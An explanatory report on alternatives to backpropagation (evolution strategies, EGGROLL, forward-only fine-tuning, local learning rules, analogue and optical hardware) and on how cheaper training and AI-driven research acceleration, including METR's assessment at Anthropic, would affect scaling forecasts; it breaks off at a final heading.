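The chip must also compute the derivative of each operation in the forward pass. This is easy for a digital chip, which multiplies by the same weights in reverse. In an analogue circuit, each component behaves slightly differently, so the derivatives calculated from the design don't quite match what the circuit does. Some operations have no useful derivative. If a model rounds its results to whole numbers, a tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change them, so the gradient is zero.

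Finally, backpropagation needs fairly precise numbers, which is why even 8-bit and 4-bit training keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights.

An algorithm that used only forward passes would avoid these requirements. Any chip that could run a model could also train it, including chips designed only for inference and chips that handle only integers. But training would not necessarily take less computation.

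### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies estimate the gradient by trial and error. In each step, the training program:

1. makes N copies of the model and adds different random noise to the weights of each copy
2. runs every copy on some text or tasks and gives it a score
3. averages the noise, weighted by the scores, and moves the original weights in that direction.

If ε is the noise added to a copy, σ its size and f the copy's score, the estimate is

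gradient ≈ (1/(Nσ)) × Σ fε.

Suppose a model has only two weights. Raising the first by one unit improves the score by 3, and raising the second by one unit improves it by 1, so the true gradient is (3, 1). A copy with both weights raised by one unit gains 4 points, which gives an estimate of (4, 4). A copy with the first weight raised and the second lowered gains 2 points, which gives an estimate of (2, −2). The average of the two estimates is the true gradient, (3, 1). Either copy alone would give a poor estimate for the second weight, because most of the change in the score came from the first.

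In a language model, the estimate for each weight is mixed up with the effects of billions of others. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, give a formula for the resulting error. It assumes that the program tests each direction of noise both forwards and backwards, and that the score changes in proportion to the weights:

average squared error ÷ squared length of the true gradient = (d + 1)/N,

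where d is the number of weights and N the number of directions. A model with 70 billion parameters would therefore need about 70 billion directions, or 140 billion forward passes, just to bring the error down to the size of the gradient. Backpropagation computes the exact gradient for the same text at the cost of about three forward passes.

Kaya and Hashemi's measurements agree with the formula. They took small blocks of 16 by 16 weights from Qwen3-0.6B, a language model from Alibaba, and estimated the gradient from 8,192 directions. The estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with the gradient from backpropagation, where 1 means that the two point in exactly the same direction. This took 32 directions per weight, so the same accuracy for one matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights would take over 500 million directions.

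Training can tolerate much noisier estimates because random errors partly cancel out over many steps, but each step has to be smaller. Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Savings at What Cost?*, calculate that the largest safe step shrinks by a factor of roughly 1 + (d + 1)/N, so a developer who runs fewer forward passes per step needs more steps.

Evolution strategies belong to a family called zeroth-order methods, which use only scores and never compute a gradient directly. Liu, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that these methods are underexplored rather than weak. They accept that the error grows with the number of weights and that most attempts to train from scratch have used small networks, but they blame much of the difficulty on adding independent noise to every weight. A program could instead restrict the noise to a few thousand well-chosen combinations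 of weights, so that the error would depend on the number of combinations rather than the number of weights.

This reduces the noise but limits what the model can learn, because each update can only move the weights along the chosen combinations. That may be enough for fine-tuning. Pre-training has to change the weights in many more ways, so the program would have to keep choosing new combinations, and choosing them well is hard without the gradient.

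### EGGROLL

Evolution strategies also used to run very slowly on GPUs. If every copy of the model has its own noise in every weight, the chip must fetch a full set of weights for each copy and uses each weight only once. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) calculate that this gives less than one operation per byte fetched, while an H100 needs about 300 to use its full computing speed. Their method, EGGROLL, fixes this by giving the noise a simpler structure.

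For a weight matrix M with 8,192 rows and columns, ordinary noise is another matrix with 67 million random numbers. EGGROLL instead generates two lists, a and b, of 8,192 random numbers each, and multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. This gives a full-sized matrix, abᵀ, from only 16,384 numbers. The program never has to write out the matrix, because for an input x

(M + σabᵀ)x = Mx + σa(bᵀx).

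The first term uses the same weights for every copy, so the chip can process all the copies in one large matrix multiplication. The second term differs for each copy but takes very little arithmetic. Every input in a batch can therefore have its own noise. For matrices of this size, an H100 needs a batch of at least 352 inputs to stay busy, compared with 324 for ordinary inference.

With large populations and models of a billion parameters, EGGROLL trains about a hundred times as fast as ordinary evolution strategies. It processes text at up to 91% of the speed of pure inference. But it may have to process the same text thousands of times to get a usable estimate, so that figure doesn't show how fast it trains compared with backpropagation.

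Noise of the form abᵀ, called rank-one noise, is much less varied than ordinary noise. This matters little because the update adds up the noise from many copies, so it can still change the matrix in any direction. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that for a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, rank-one noise increases the squared error by only 0.098%. They also built an artificial problem in which it pushes the weights away from the best solution, but the effect disappears when the noise is small enough.

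Sarkar and colleagues prove that, with small enough noise, EGGROLL's average update approaches the true gradient as models grow. But the proof applies to the average over an unlimited population, and with a limited one, the error still grows with the number of weights.

#### Training a model from scratch

To show what EGGROLL makes possible, Sarkar and colleagues trained EGG, a language model that would be very hard to train with backpropagation. EGG predicts text one character at a time. It is a recurrent network, which reads text in order and keeps a running memory of it. It has six layers and, by their formula, about 4.9 million weights.

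EGG uses only integers for its calculations and its weights, which range from −127 to 127. It has no activation functions, the nonlinear steps that neural networks normally need between matrix multiplications. When a result is too large for 8 bits, the chip replaces it with the limit, which provides enough nonlinearity.

The training program tests copies of the model in pairs with opposite noise and records only which of the two predicted the text better. It then adds up the results for each weight and moves the weight up or down by one if the total passes a threshold. Unlike BitNet, EGG therefore never needs a high-precision copy of its weights.

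Sarkar and colleagues tried populations from 2 to 1,048,576. The largest reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each character using the model's predictions. A transformer with the same number of layers and width, trained by backpropagation on the same amount of text per step, reached 3.58. Small populations did much worse.

Reaching the lower loss took far more computation. Each step used 16 passages of text, and each copy read 100 characters, so about 65,000 copies read each passage. A forward pass takes a third as many operations as training with backpropagation, so EGG needed roughly 22,000 times as many operations as backpropagation would need to train a model of that size on the same text. The two methods would have used the same number of operations if only three copies had read each passage.

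Sarkar and colleagues report a smaller ratio in GPU-hours, about 180, probably because 1,600 characters are far too few to keep a GPU busy with ordinary training. They also report that an earlier version of the EGG experiment processed 10 million characters per second on one H100. At that speed, one step with the largest population takes about 10 seconds. The arithmetic for backpropagation on the same 1,600 characters takes an H100 less than a thousandth of a second, so the transformer's GPU must have spent most of its time on other things. In a large run that kept the chips busy, the ratio in GPU-hours would be closer to the ratio in operations.

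The transformer was also a weak baseline. Its developers trained it with plain SGD (stochastic gradient descent), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, but transformers usually learn much better with AdamW or Muon. A stronger test would use one of these optimisers and give the transformer the same number of GPU-hours. Kaya and Hashemi's follow-up, from September 2026, does not resolve the question because it covers only models already pre-trained with backpropagation.

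Both models were also very poor at predicting text. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that encoding a letter of plain English takes about 3.3 bits if only the previous letter is known. The text these models were predicting was harder because it included capitals, digits and code, but a loss of 3.4 still suggests that they had learned little beyond common combinations of characters. GPT-3 achieved about 0.7 bits per byte on the Pile, the larger collection this text came from.

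Larger populations may not help much without more text. The earlier version reached 3.41 bits per byte with a population of 262,144, so quadrupling the population gained almost nothing. Further tests suggest this is because a population needs about one passage of text for every 4,096 copies. By that ratio, the largest population should have had 256 passages per step instead of 16.

The experiment shows that a language model can learn from random text samples using only integers and forward passes, which nobody had shown before at this population size. It gives no reason to expect that evolution strategies could pre-train a large model with less computation.

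#### Almost nothing to communicate

Evolution strategies have a great advantage for training on distant machines, because the machines have to exchange only scores. Each machine can recreate the random noise exactly from its seed, the number that started the random number generator. With a population of 1,048,576 tested in pairs and three possible results per pair, the scores take up about 100 kilobytes per step, whatever the size of the model. Ordinary training of a model with 10 billion parameters exchanges about 20 gigabytes per step.

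Slow connections would no longer do much to limit training over the internet. But each machine would still need enough memory for the whole model, and the extra forward passes would require many more chips than any such project has gathered.

### Fine-tuning without backpropagation

Zeroth-order methods work much better for fine-tuning. MeZO, introduced in 2023, needs only two forward passes per step, one with random noise added to the weights and one with the same noise subtracted. Panchal and colleagues report that MeZO uses up to 12 times less memory than standard backpropagation, with accuracy within 5%. According to the formula above, a single direction of noise should be almost useless in a model with billions of weights, but MeZO's developers argue that after pre-training only a small number of directions affect the loss much, so the difficulty no longer depends on the total number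 of weights.

The memory saving is smaller compared with backpropagation that recomputes some intermediate results instead of storing them all, an option most comparisons had left out. Panchal and colleagues included it when they fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion parameters on tasks such as classifying news articles and answering questions. With similar memory use, this form of backpropagation was more accurate than the alternatives, finished 21–35% sooner and needed 3.2 to 3.8 times less computation.

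These alternatives included forward-mode differentiation, which calculates exactly how the loss changes in one random direction instead of estimating it from two runs. It still measures only one direction at a time, so it did not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues recommend it as a standard comparison because, if it succeeds where a zeroth-order method fails, the failure is due to the method rather than the task. None of the ten recent papers they sampled made this comparison.

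#### Competing with reinforcement learning

Evolution strategies are most competitive with backpropagation when training provides less feedback. Ordinary training provides the correct token at every position, whereas reinforcement learning may provide only one score for an answer of several thousand tokens, and the gradient calculated from that score is a noisy estimate. Much of the computing time in reinforcement learning also goes to generating answers, which evolution strategies have to do too.

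Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, were the first to fine-tune all the weights of models with billions of parameters in this way. They used a population of only 30, although earlier projects had used 10,000 or more for much smaller networks. The task, Countdown, is to combine a few given numbers into a target number, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. They compared the results with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods:

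| Model | Before fine-tuning | PPO | GRPO (better of two versions) | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Evolution strategies outperformed reinforcement learning for every model tested. Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for every evolution strategies run, but chose the best of several settings for each reinforcement learning run. But Countdown is a narrow puzzle, and the advantage shrank on harder tasks. In March 2026 Cognizant, where much of the team works, published results on mathematics, Sudoku and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. Its *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2026) describes the mathematics results as competitive with published reinforcement learning models, not better.

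Sarkar and colleagues got similar results with EGGROLL when they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter version of RWKV-7, a recurrent language model, on Countdown. With the same hardware and time, EGGROLL reached 35% accuracy and GRPO 23%. They also trained a 14-billion-parameter version on 32 GPUs for 12 hours, which raised its score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 7% to 33%.

RWKV-7 suits EGGROLL particularly well because it is a recurrent model, so its memory use stays the same as its answers get longer, while a transformer's grows. EGGROLL could therefore generate 1,024 answers at once on each GPU, compared with 64 for GRPO. When Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen transformers, EGGROLL and GRPO performed about equally well.

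Kaya and Hashemi found a way to reduce the computation EGGROLL needs. Their version tests each direction of noise once, rather than both forwards and backwards, and compares the score with the average score of the other copies. For the same number of forward passes, this halves the squared error. It also lets the program make more updates in the same time. With a 14-billion-parameter model, about 29 hours of training allowed 523 updates on average instead of 200, and accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 44.7% to 52.8%.

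These experiments also suggest that fine-tuning tolerates noise well. The new version's gains came from making more updates. When both versions made the same number of updates with the same number of forward passes, the new version had half the squared error, but its accuracy was almost the same in nearly every test.

The size of the noise matters much more. Kaya and Hashemi found that quadrupling the noise cut the average reward by 70–100% in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, although Cognizant presents evolution strategies as less sensitive to their settings than reinforcement learning.

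Fine-tuning with evolution strategies could therefore move some post-training to chips that can only run models. This would become more valuable as post-training takes a larger share of the compute. But all the models in these experiments had first gone through ordinary pre-training, and the methods work because of it.

### Local learning rules

Other researchers use local learning rules, which still adjust each layer deliberately but avoid sending exact gradients through the whole network. Each layer learns mainly from information available nearby. In principle, a chip could then update all the network's layers at once and store each weight next to the circuit that changes it.

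Geoffrey Hinton's forward-forward algorithm trains a network on real examples, such as an image with its correct label, and false ones, such as an image with the wrong label. Each layer learns to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to false ones, without needing information from the layers above it.

Spyra compared forward-forward with backpropagation on identical networks, tuned both carefully, and measured the GPU's energy use directly. The tasks were recognising handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, and the largest network had about 14 million weights. Forward-forward was about as accurate as backpropagation but took 4 to 13 times as long and used 3 to 10 times as much energy. It didn't even save memory, because the program had to manage separate data and optimisers for each layer.

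A newer rule, mono-forward, did better. It gives each layer its own small set of extra weights for guessing the correct label, and trains the layer to improve that guess. Spyra found that it was more accurate than backpropagation, used up to 41% less energy and finished up to 34% sooner. However, the networks had only fully connected layers, which are a poor choice for images, and the hardest task was CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 tiny pictures in 100 categories.

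Cascaded-forward is a related method with a better design. Spyra tested it on a convolutional network, the usual type for images. On CIFAR-100, its better version reached 48% accuracy, compared with 53% for backpropagation, despite making seven times as many passes through the training data. It matched or beat backpropagation on the easier tasks, so the disadvantage appeared as the task became harder, which is a bad sign for language models.

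Other local rules have not yet produced a strong language model either:

- Feedback alignment sends the error back through fixed random weights instead of the network's own weights in reverse. The network can adjust itself so that this random signal becomes useful, but in deep networks the signal often stops pointing in the same direction as the true gradient.
- In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the network settles into a state with small prediction errors before it changes any weights. In 2025 researchers trained networks with more than 100 layers in this way, but only on simple image tasks. Settling also takes many rounds of computation for each example.
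- NoProp, also from 2025, trains each block of the network separately to turn a noisy version of the correct answer into a cleaner one. Its developers tested it on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

None of these experiments measured energy savings on a language model of useful size. A 41% saving would be valuable, but it is small compared with the several-fold yearly gains from better training methods and data. It would also disappear if the local rule needed twice as many training steps.

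### Other kinds of computer

Local rules and forward-only methods may be more useful on machines that compute very differently from GPUs. Several kinds of physical computer can multiply matrices or draw random samples using very little energy. Most have so far only run networks that were trained on other hardware, or have trained very small ones.

Analogue in-memory chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny device. When voltages representing the input pass through a grid of these devices, the output currents are the result of the matrix multiplication. The chip doesn't have to fetch the weights, which saves most of the energy. In 2023 IBM researchers ran a speech recognition network with about 45 million weights on such chips, but they had trained it in software. Training on the chips is harder because the conductances have to be changed many times by small, accurate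 amounts, and the devices respond unevenly. A 2018 IBM project trained networks with about 200,000 weights using a mixture of analogue memory and software.

Optical computers use light instead of electric current. In 2023 a team at Stanford trained a very small network on an optical chip by sending light through it in both directions, which amounts to physical backpropagation. In 2024 a French-led team trained a transformer with over a billion parameters using a form of feedback alignment. The optical device only multiplied the error signal by fixed random weights, while electronic chips did the forward pass and updated the model's weights.

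Brain-inspired, or neuromorphic, chips consist of artificial neurons that send brief pulses and use little energy when nothing changes. Researchers have adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Intel's Loihi 2 chip, but the model was first trained on GPUs. SpikingBrain, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also relied on GPUs for training. Its two larger models, with 7 and 76 billion parameters, imitate neurons that fire in pulses. The developers started from one of Alibaba's Qwen models and continued its training with backpropagation on hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. SpikingBrain is therefore evidence that developers can train such models without Nvidia's GPUs, but they still needed another company's.

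Thermodynamic computers draw samples using the natural random fluctuations in a circuit, which digital chips have to imitate with arithmetic. In 2025 the start-up Extropic estimated that its design could generate small pictures of clothing with about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU. The estimate comes from simulations on a very simple task, and it covers the energy used to run a trained model, not to train one.

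#### A learning rule for physical machines

Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio published in 2017, lets a physical system find its own gradients. It applies to systems that settle into a state of low energy, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Training takes two phases:

1. The machine receives an input and settles freely. Its output is the prediction.
2. A weak force of strength β pushes the output slightly towards the correct answer, and the machine settles again.

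Each weight then changes according to the difference between the two states. In a simple version, the weight connecting two neurons with activities x and y changes in proportion to

(xy in the second phase − xy in the first phase) ÷ β.

If the activities are 0.50 and 0.40 before a push of strength β = 0.1, and 0.52 and 0.45 after it, the change is proportional to (0.234 − 0.200) ÷ 0.1 = 0.34. As β approaches zero, the result approaches the true gradient. The machine needs no separate backward pass and no exact model of its own components, because the same physical process runs in both phases.

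This would suit analogue hardware well, but it requires a network whose connections work equally in both directions, and a transformer's do not. The machine also has to measure small differences accurately despite its own noise. In 2024 researchers in France used the method to train a small network to recognise handwritten digits on a D-Wave machine, a computer that settles into low-energy states. A frontier language model has many thousands of times as many weights as that network.

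### The hardware lottery

These poor results may partly reflect the chips that researchers have. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker argued that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers knew about backpropagation by the 1980s, but deep networks would have looked like a dead end if judged by their results on the computers of 1990. They became dominant only after 2012, when researchers had learned to train them on GPUs.

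Almost all tests of alternatives to backpropagation run on GPUs, with software that engineers have spent years optimising for backpropagation. The effect is visible in Spyra's measurements, where the GPU ran at a high, steady speed during backpropagation but kept stalling during forward-forward, probably because that work consisted of many small operations in sequence.

But the same measurements suggest that unsuitable hardware was only part of the problem. On the clothing pictures, forward-forward took 13 times as long as backpropagation because it needed almost six times as many passes through the data and each pass took about 2.3 times as long. A better chip could reduce the time per pass, but the number of passes depends on how well the algorithm learns. The noise in evolution strategies is also statistical, so no chip can remove it. For EGG's training to match backpropagation, the hardware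 would have to make forward passes about 22,000 times more efficient relative to backpropagation.

EGGROLL also shows that researchers can sometimes adapt an algorithm to existing hardware instead of waiting for better hardware. Evolution strategies were badly suited to GPUs, so Sarkar and colleagues changed the noise until most of the work became one large matrix multiplication. They used 8-bit integers because these are the fastest format on an H100. The resulting method needs neither gradients nor high precision, and an integer-only chip could run it. But the chip would still have to be extremely good at multiplying large matrices in parallel, and training would need many more of those multiplications than it does now.

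## What would a large fall in compute requirements do to scaling forecasts?

Forecasts of AI progress often start by estimating the growth in training compute from how fast developers will add chips, how much faster each new chip will be and how long training runs will last. Multiplying this growth by the gain in compute efficiency gives the growth in effective compute, and past models show roughly how capability rises with effective compute. If training compute grows 5× a year and efficiency 3×, effective compute grows 15× a year, and a thousandfold rise takes about 2.6 years.

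### Sudden cuts and faster rates

If training compute grows 5× a year, a one-time tenfold cut in the compute needed for a given capability would equal about 17 months of growth (log 10 ÷ log 5 = 1.43 years), and a hundredfold cut about 34 months. The effect on most forecasts would be smaller, because they already assume that efficiency will improve. If effective compute, which includes those efficiency gains, grows 15× a year, a tenfold cut would bring every later milestone forward by about 10 months and a hundredfold cut by about 20.

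A faster yearly rate of efficiency improvement has a different effect. The table shows how many years effective compute would take to reach three milestones. The last column assumes that efficiency improves 10× a year instead of 3×.

| Rise in effective compute | No change | One-off tenfold cut | One-off hundredfold cut | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousandfold | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
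| Millionfold | 5.1 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Billionfold | 7.7 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 5.3 |

A one-off cut in compute requirements brings every milestone forward by the same amount of time, while a faster rate of decline brings later milestones forward by more. Over the next two years, a tenfold cut and the faster rate would be hard to tell apart.

At 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in effective compute, a tenfold cut in compute requirements would raise the best model's score by about 9 points. That would be a large gain, but smaller than the 12-point gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

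All of this assumes that the new method works in the largest runs. Suppose a method cuts compute tenfold at 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 can perform in three days, but loses about a third of its advantage with every tenfold increase in compute. It would cut compute by a factor of 2.2 at 10²⁴ FLOP and save nothing at 10²⁶. A university could do ten times as much research on the same budget, but the forecast for frontier models would hardly change.

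Such disappointments seem to be common. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Other innovations work better at large scale. Training GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time, but the same idea greatly improved much larger models. A saving measured at one small scale is therefore weak evidence of the saving at the frontier, and a forecaster needs to know how it changes as training runs grow.

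### Would developers spend less?

If training a frontier model suddenly cost a tenth as much, a developer could keep the savings or spend the same amount on a better model. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found many new uses for cheaper power. Many people expect compute to follow the same pattern.

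The effect on spending depends on how strongly demand responds to price. If the price of effective compute falls to a tenth of its previous level, spending changes by a factor of 10^(e−1), where e is the price elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 1.5, developers would spend about three times as much as before. With an elasticity of 0.5, they would spend about a third as much.

There are good reasons to expect an elasticity above 1. Rivals usually learn of a new method within months, so a developer who kept the savings would soon fall behind one who reinvested them. Better models also attract more customers, whose payments fund more chips. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that revenue at the frontier companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and at an annualised 8× in 2026. Revenue has recently grown faster than the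 cost of frontier training runs, which has risen about 3.5× a year.

DeepSeek's releases were a well-known test of whether lower compute requirements reduce demand for chips. On 27 January 2025, a week after the company released its reasoning model R1, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors worried that developers would need fewer chips. Developers instead bought more, and OpenAI roughly tripled its computing capacity during 2025 and nearly doubled its spending on R&D compute. DeepSeek also increased its compute use, on a smaller scale. Pre-training V4-Pro took about three times as much compute as pre-training V3.

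Spending kept growing after a cheap, capable model appeared, but this does not show that the model caused the increase. OpenAI and its partners had announced a $500 billion plan for data centres six days before Nvidia's shares fell, so much of the growth was already planned. The longer record is more persuasive, because efficiency has improved several-fold a year since at least 2020 and spending on frontier training has still risen.

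Spending would fall if customers stopped paying more for better models, for example because existing ones already did most of what they wanted. It would also fall if a new method reached its best results with little compute and gained nothing from more. If rivals could match each new model within weeks at a hundredth of the cost, the first developer might never earn back its investment, and fewer companies would pay to go first. A fall in compute requirements that helped followers much more than leaders could therefore slow progress at the frontier.

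Todd's figures also depend heavily on Anthropic. Its revenue has been growing about 10× a year, compared with 3–4× for OpenAI, so total revenue growth has accelerated partly because Anthropic now makes up more of the total. If Anthropic's growth slowed, the money for larger training runs would grow more slowly too.

Even when total spending rises, a developer's largest training run may shrink for a while, as OpenAI's did with GPT-5. A forecaster who watched only the largest runs would have concluded that scaling had stopped.

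### The limits on scaling to 2030

Training compute can't grow 5× a year indefinitely. If it did so for five years after Grok 4, a run in mid-2030 would use about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If costs rose 3.4× a year, that run would cost about $220 billion. The next table shows what the run would require, with and without a one-off cut in the compute needed to train an equally capable model. The figures are for 100-day runs at 40% utilisation, on chips that do as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200.

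| | On trend | After a tenfold cut | After a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | 1.6 × 10²⁹ | 1.6 × 10²⁸ |
| Cost | $220 billion | $22 billion | $2.2 billion |
| H100-equivalents | 460 million | 46 million | 4.6 million |
| Power | 380 gigawatts | 38 gigawatts | 3.8 gigawatts |

The 380 gigawatts in the first column is two hundred times OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025, so a run of that size won't be feasible unless chips improve enormously. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, with electrical power as the tightest limit, followed by the supply of chips. The trend leads to about eight times that much compute, so a tenfold cut in compute requirements would be just enough to keep capability growing as before.

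Whether the limits would bind later depends on how developers use the savings. If they aimed only for the capability they had already planned, each tenfold cut in compute requirements would postpone every limit by about 17 months. If they kept buying all the chips and power they could get, they would train better models, but the limits would bind on the same date as before because better algorithms do not speed up the construction of power stations. The evidence on spending suggests that the second outcome is more likely.

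Once hardware growth slows, the yearly efficiency gain matters much more. With no growth in training compute, a thousandfold rise in effective compute would take 6.3 years if efficiency improved 3× a year and 3 years if it improved 10× a year. But 6.3 years could be too optimistic, because some of the past efficiency gains appeared only as training runs grew, which makes it misleading to multiply the two trends as if they were separate.

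Faster progress would also limit the length of runs. Suppose a developer has a fixed release date and must choose its training method before the run starts. Starting earlier gives the run more time but commits it to an older method. If efficiency grows at a continuous rate g, a run of length L has an effective compute proportional to

L × e^(−gL),

which is highest when L = 1/g. At 3× a year, g is ln 3, or 1.10, and the best length is about 11 months. At 10× a year, it is about 5 months. Developers can improve their data and settings partway through a run, so the real limit is less strict. Still, rapid progress makes it less worthwhile to gain compute by training for longer.

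### AI that improves its own training

The efficiency gain has so far been an outside assumption, but it might depend on AI itself. If AI systems did the research that makes training more efficient, better methods would produce more or better AI researchers, which would find still better methods. In a software intelligence explosion, this loop would keep accelerating without more hardware. That would weaken the dependence on hardware faster than anything else described so far.

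Whether the loop accelerates depends on the returns to research, usually written r. Epoch AI defines r so that doubling the total research ever done multiplies compute efficiency by 2^r. If efficiency doubles, r is 1, and if it quadruples, r is 2.

If R is the total research so far, efficiency is proportional to R^r. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of efficiency lets those chips do twice as much research, then R grows at a rate proportional to R^r. Each doubling of R therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, so the threshold is r = 1, above which each doubling is faster than the last.

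If r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 8.5 months, the third takes 6 months and the tenth takes about two weeks. If r is 0.5, the first three doublings take 12, 17 and 24 months, and progress keeps slowing.

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Many assume that efficiency has improved by only 3× a year. Anson Ho of Epoch AI now favours 10×, and expects this correction to raise the estimates several-fold. By the definition above, it would roughly double them (ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1), which would still raise many of them above 1.

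#### Experiments need chips

The calculation assumes that research needs only researchers. In practice, somebody also has to test each idea, and tests use compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45.

Ten times the labour with the same chips would make progress only 3.5 times as fast. With compute fixed, the threshold for r rises from 1 to 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Better methods could lower it again by reducing the compute each experiment needs. That helps less if researchers have to test ideas on models as large as the latest frontier models, which keep growing.

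The formula assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for missing compute, which is fairly optimistic. Extra labour would help less under a strict bottleneck. Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has considered the case where coding used to take half of a research team's time and nothing can replace the other half. Even instant coding would then at most double the team's output.

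In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model led to opposite conclusions. In the baseline version, labour and compute were substitutes, so many more AI researchers could keep progress going on the same chips. The second version accounted for the growth of frontier models, which limits how many experiments a company can run at that size. Labour and compute were then complements, and extra researchers would soon run out of useful work.

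Data on four companies aren't enough to show which version is right. Paino's experience supports the second version, because small experiments evidently don't show which ideas will work in large runs.

Algorithms whose benefits grow with scale add another bottleneck. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would be like Forethought's developer who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. That developer's efficiency doubled only about half as often as that of a developer whose runs kept growing. Almost all of the smaller developer's gain came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and the AI researchers would have to discover an equivalent advance.

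Forethought argues that the same evidence could support the case for an explosion. If each increase in compute makes new kinds of algorithm worthwhile, past progress is weak evidence of what researchers would find at much larger scales. An explosion that began when developers could train models with 10³² FLOP might draw on many methods that are useless at 10²⁷ FLOP. Those methods would also be easier to notice. A badly built transformer might still be a hundred times as efficient as an LSTM in today's largest runs, so a researcher would not need much skill to see that it was better.

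Better data could also get around the bottleneck. AI systems might write better training tasks for reinforcement learning without needing larger runs. Ho thinks this is possible but leans against an explosion, because researchers would probably have already found any easy gains at a fixed level of compute. He still gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year of automating AI research.

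### The speed-up at Anthropic

Until recently, this debate relied mostly on public data about old models. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic, a leading AI company, to examine the loop from the inside. They had access to internal data on training and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and they interviewed about fifteen employees.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is that the models' scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

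The result is sensitive to the choice of data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1× to 2.9×, and including models from all developers gives 1.4×. Unreleased models also strongly affect the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that a single jump with Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate, could explain the data from public models alone. The newer internal models make that explanation hard to maintain.

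METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If capability follows effective compute, doubling the pace of progress means that effective compute grows 15² = 225× a year instead of 15×. With training compute still growing 5× a year, the yearly efficiency gain would have to rise from 3× to 45×. If progress sped up by only 1.3×, METR's low figure, the gain would rise to about 7×. If it sped up by 3×, the high figure, the gain would rise to 675×. The calculation is crude, because models can also improve by using more compute for each answer, but it shows how much a forecast depends on the size of the speedup.

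#### How much was due to AI?

METR guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. Employees told METR that AI does this mainly by helping human researchers, not by doing important research itself. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. In Greenblatt's formula, 12 times the labour with the same compute would make progress 3.9 times as fast. METR's estimate is about half that, so either the employees were too optimistic or compute limits research more than the formula implies.

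Tadepalli explains the speed-up differently. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a reason to give them more compute. Once he accounts for this increase in R&D compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to less than half. This is compatible with METR's finding on training compute, since a company can increase compute for experiments faster than before without doing the same for training runs.

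Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treated the speed-up as evidence against strong compute bottlenecks. If progress doubled because labour increased while compute growth stayed on trend, scarce compute can't have been holding research back much. That argument is much weaker if growth in R&D compute also accelerated. Davidson made only a minor update on this point and thinks bottlenecks could still appear later. He is more confident that AI will soon automate AI research than that an intelligence explosion will follow, and expects automation to make progress two to three times as fast even without one.

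Besides the past year, the case for continued acceleration rests on an assessment by METR, which saw no sign that algorithms, data or compute for training and experiments would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. METR's staff had access to the company's internal forecasts, unlike outside sceptics. But their view of the bottlenecks changed several times as they learned more, and they say they may have missed important ones. A year of growing hardware is also poor evidence of what would happen if that growth stopped.

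#### What Anthropic withheld

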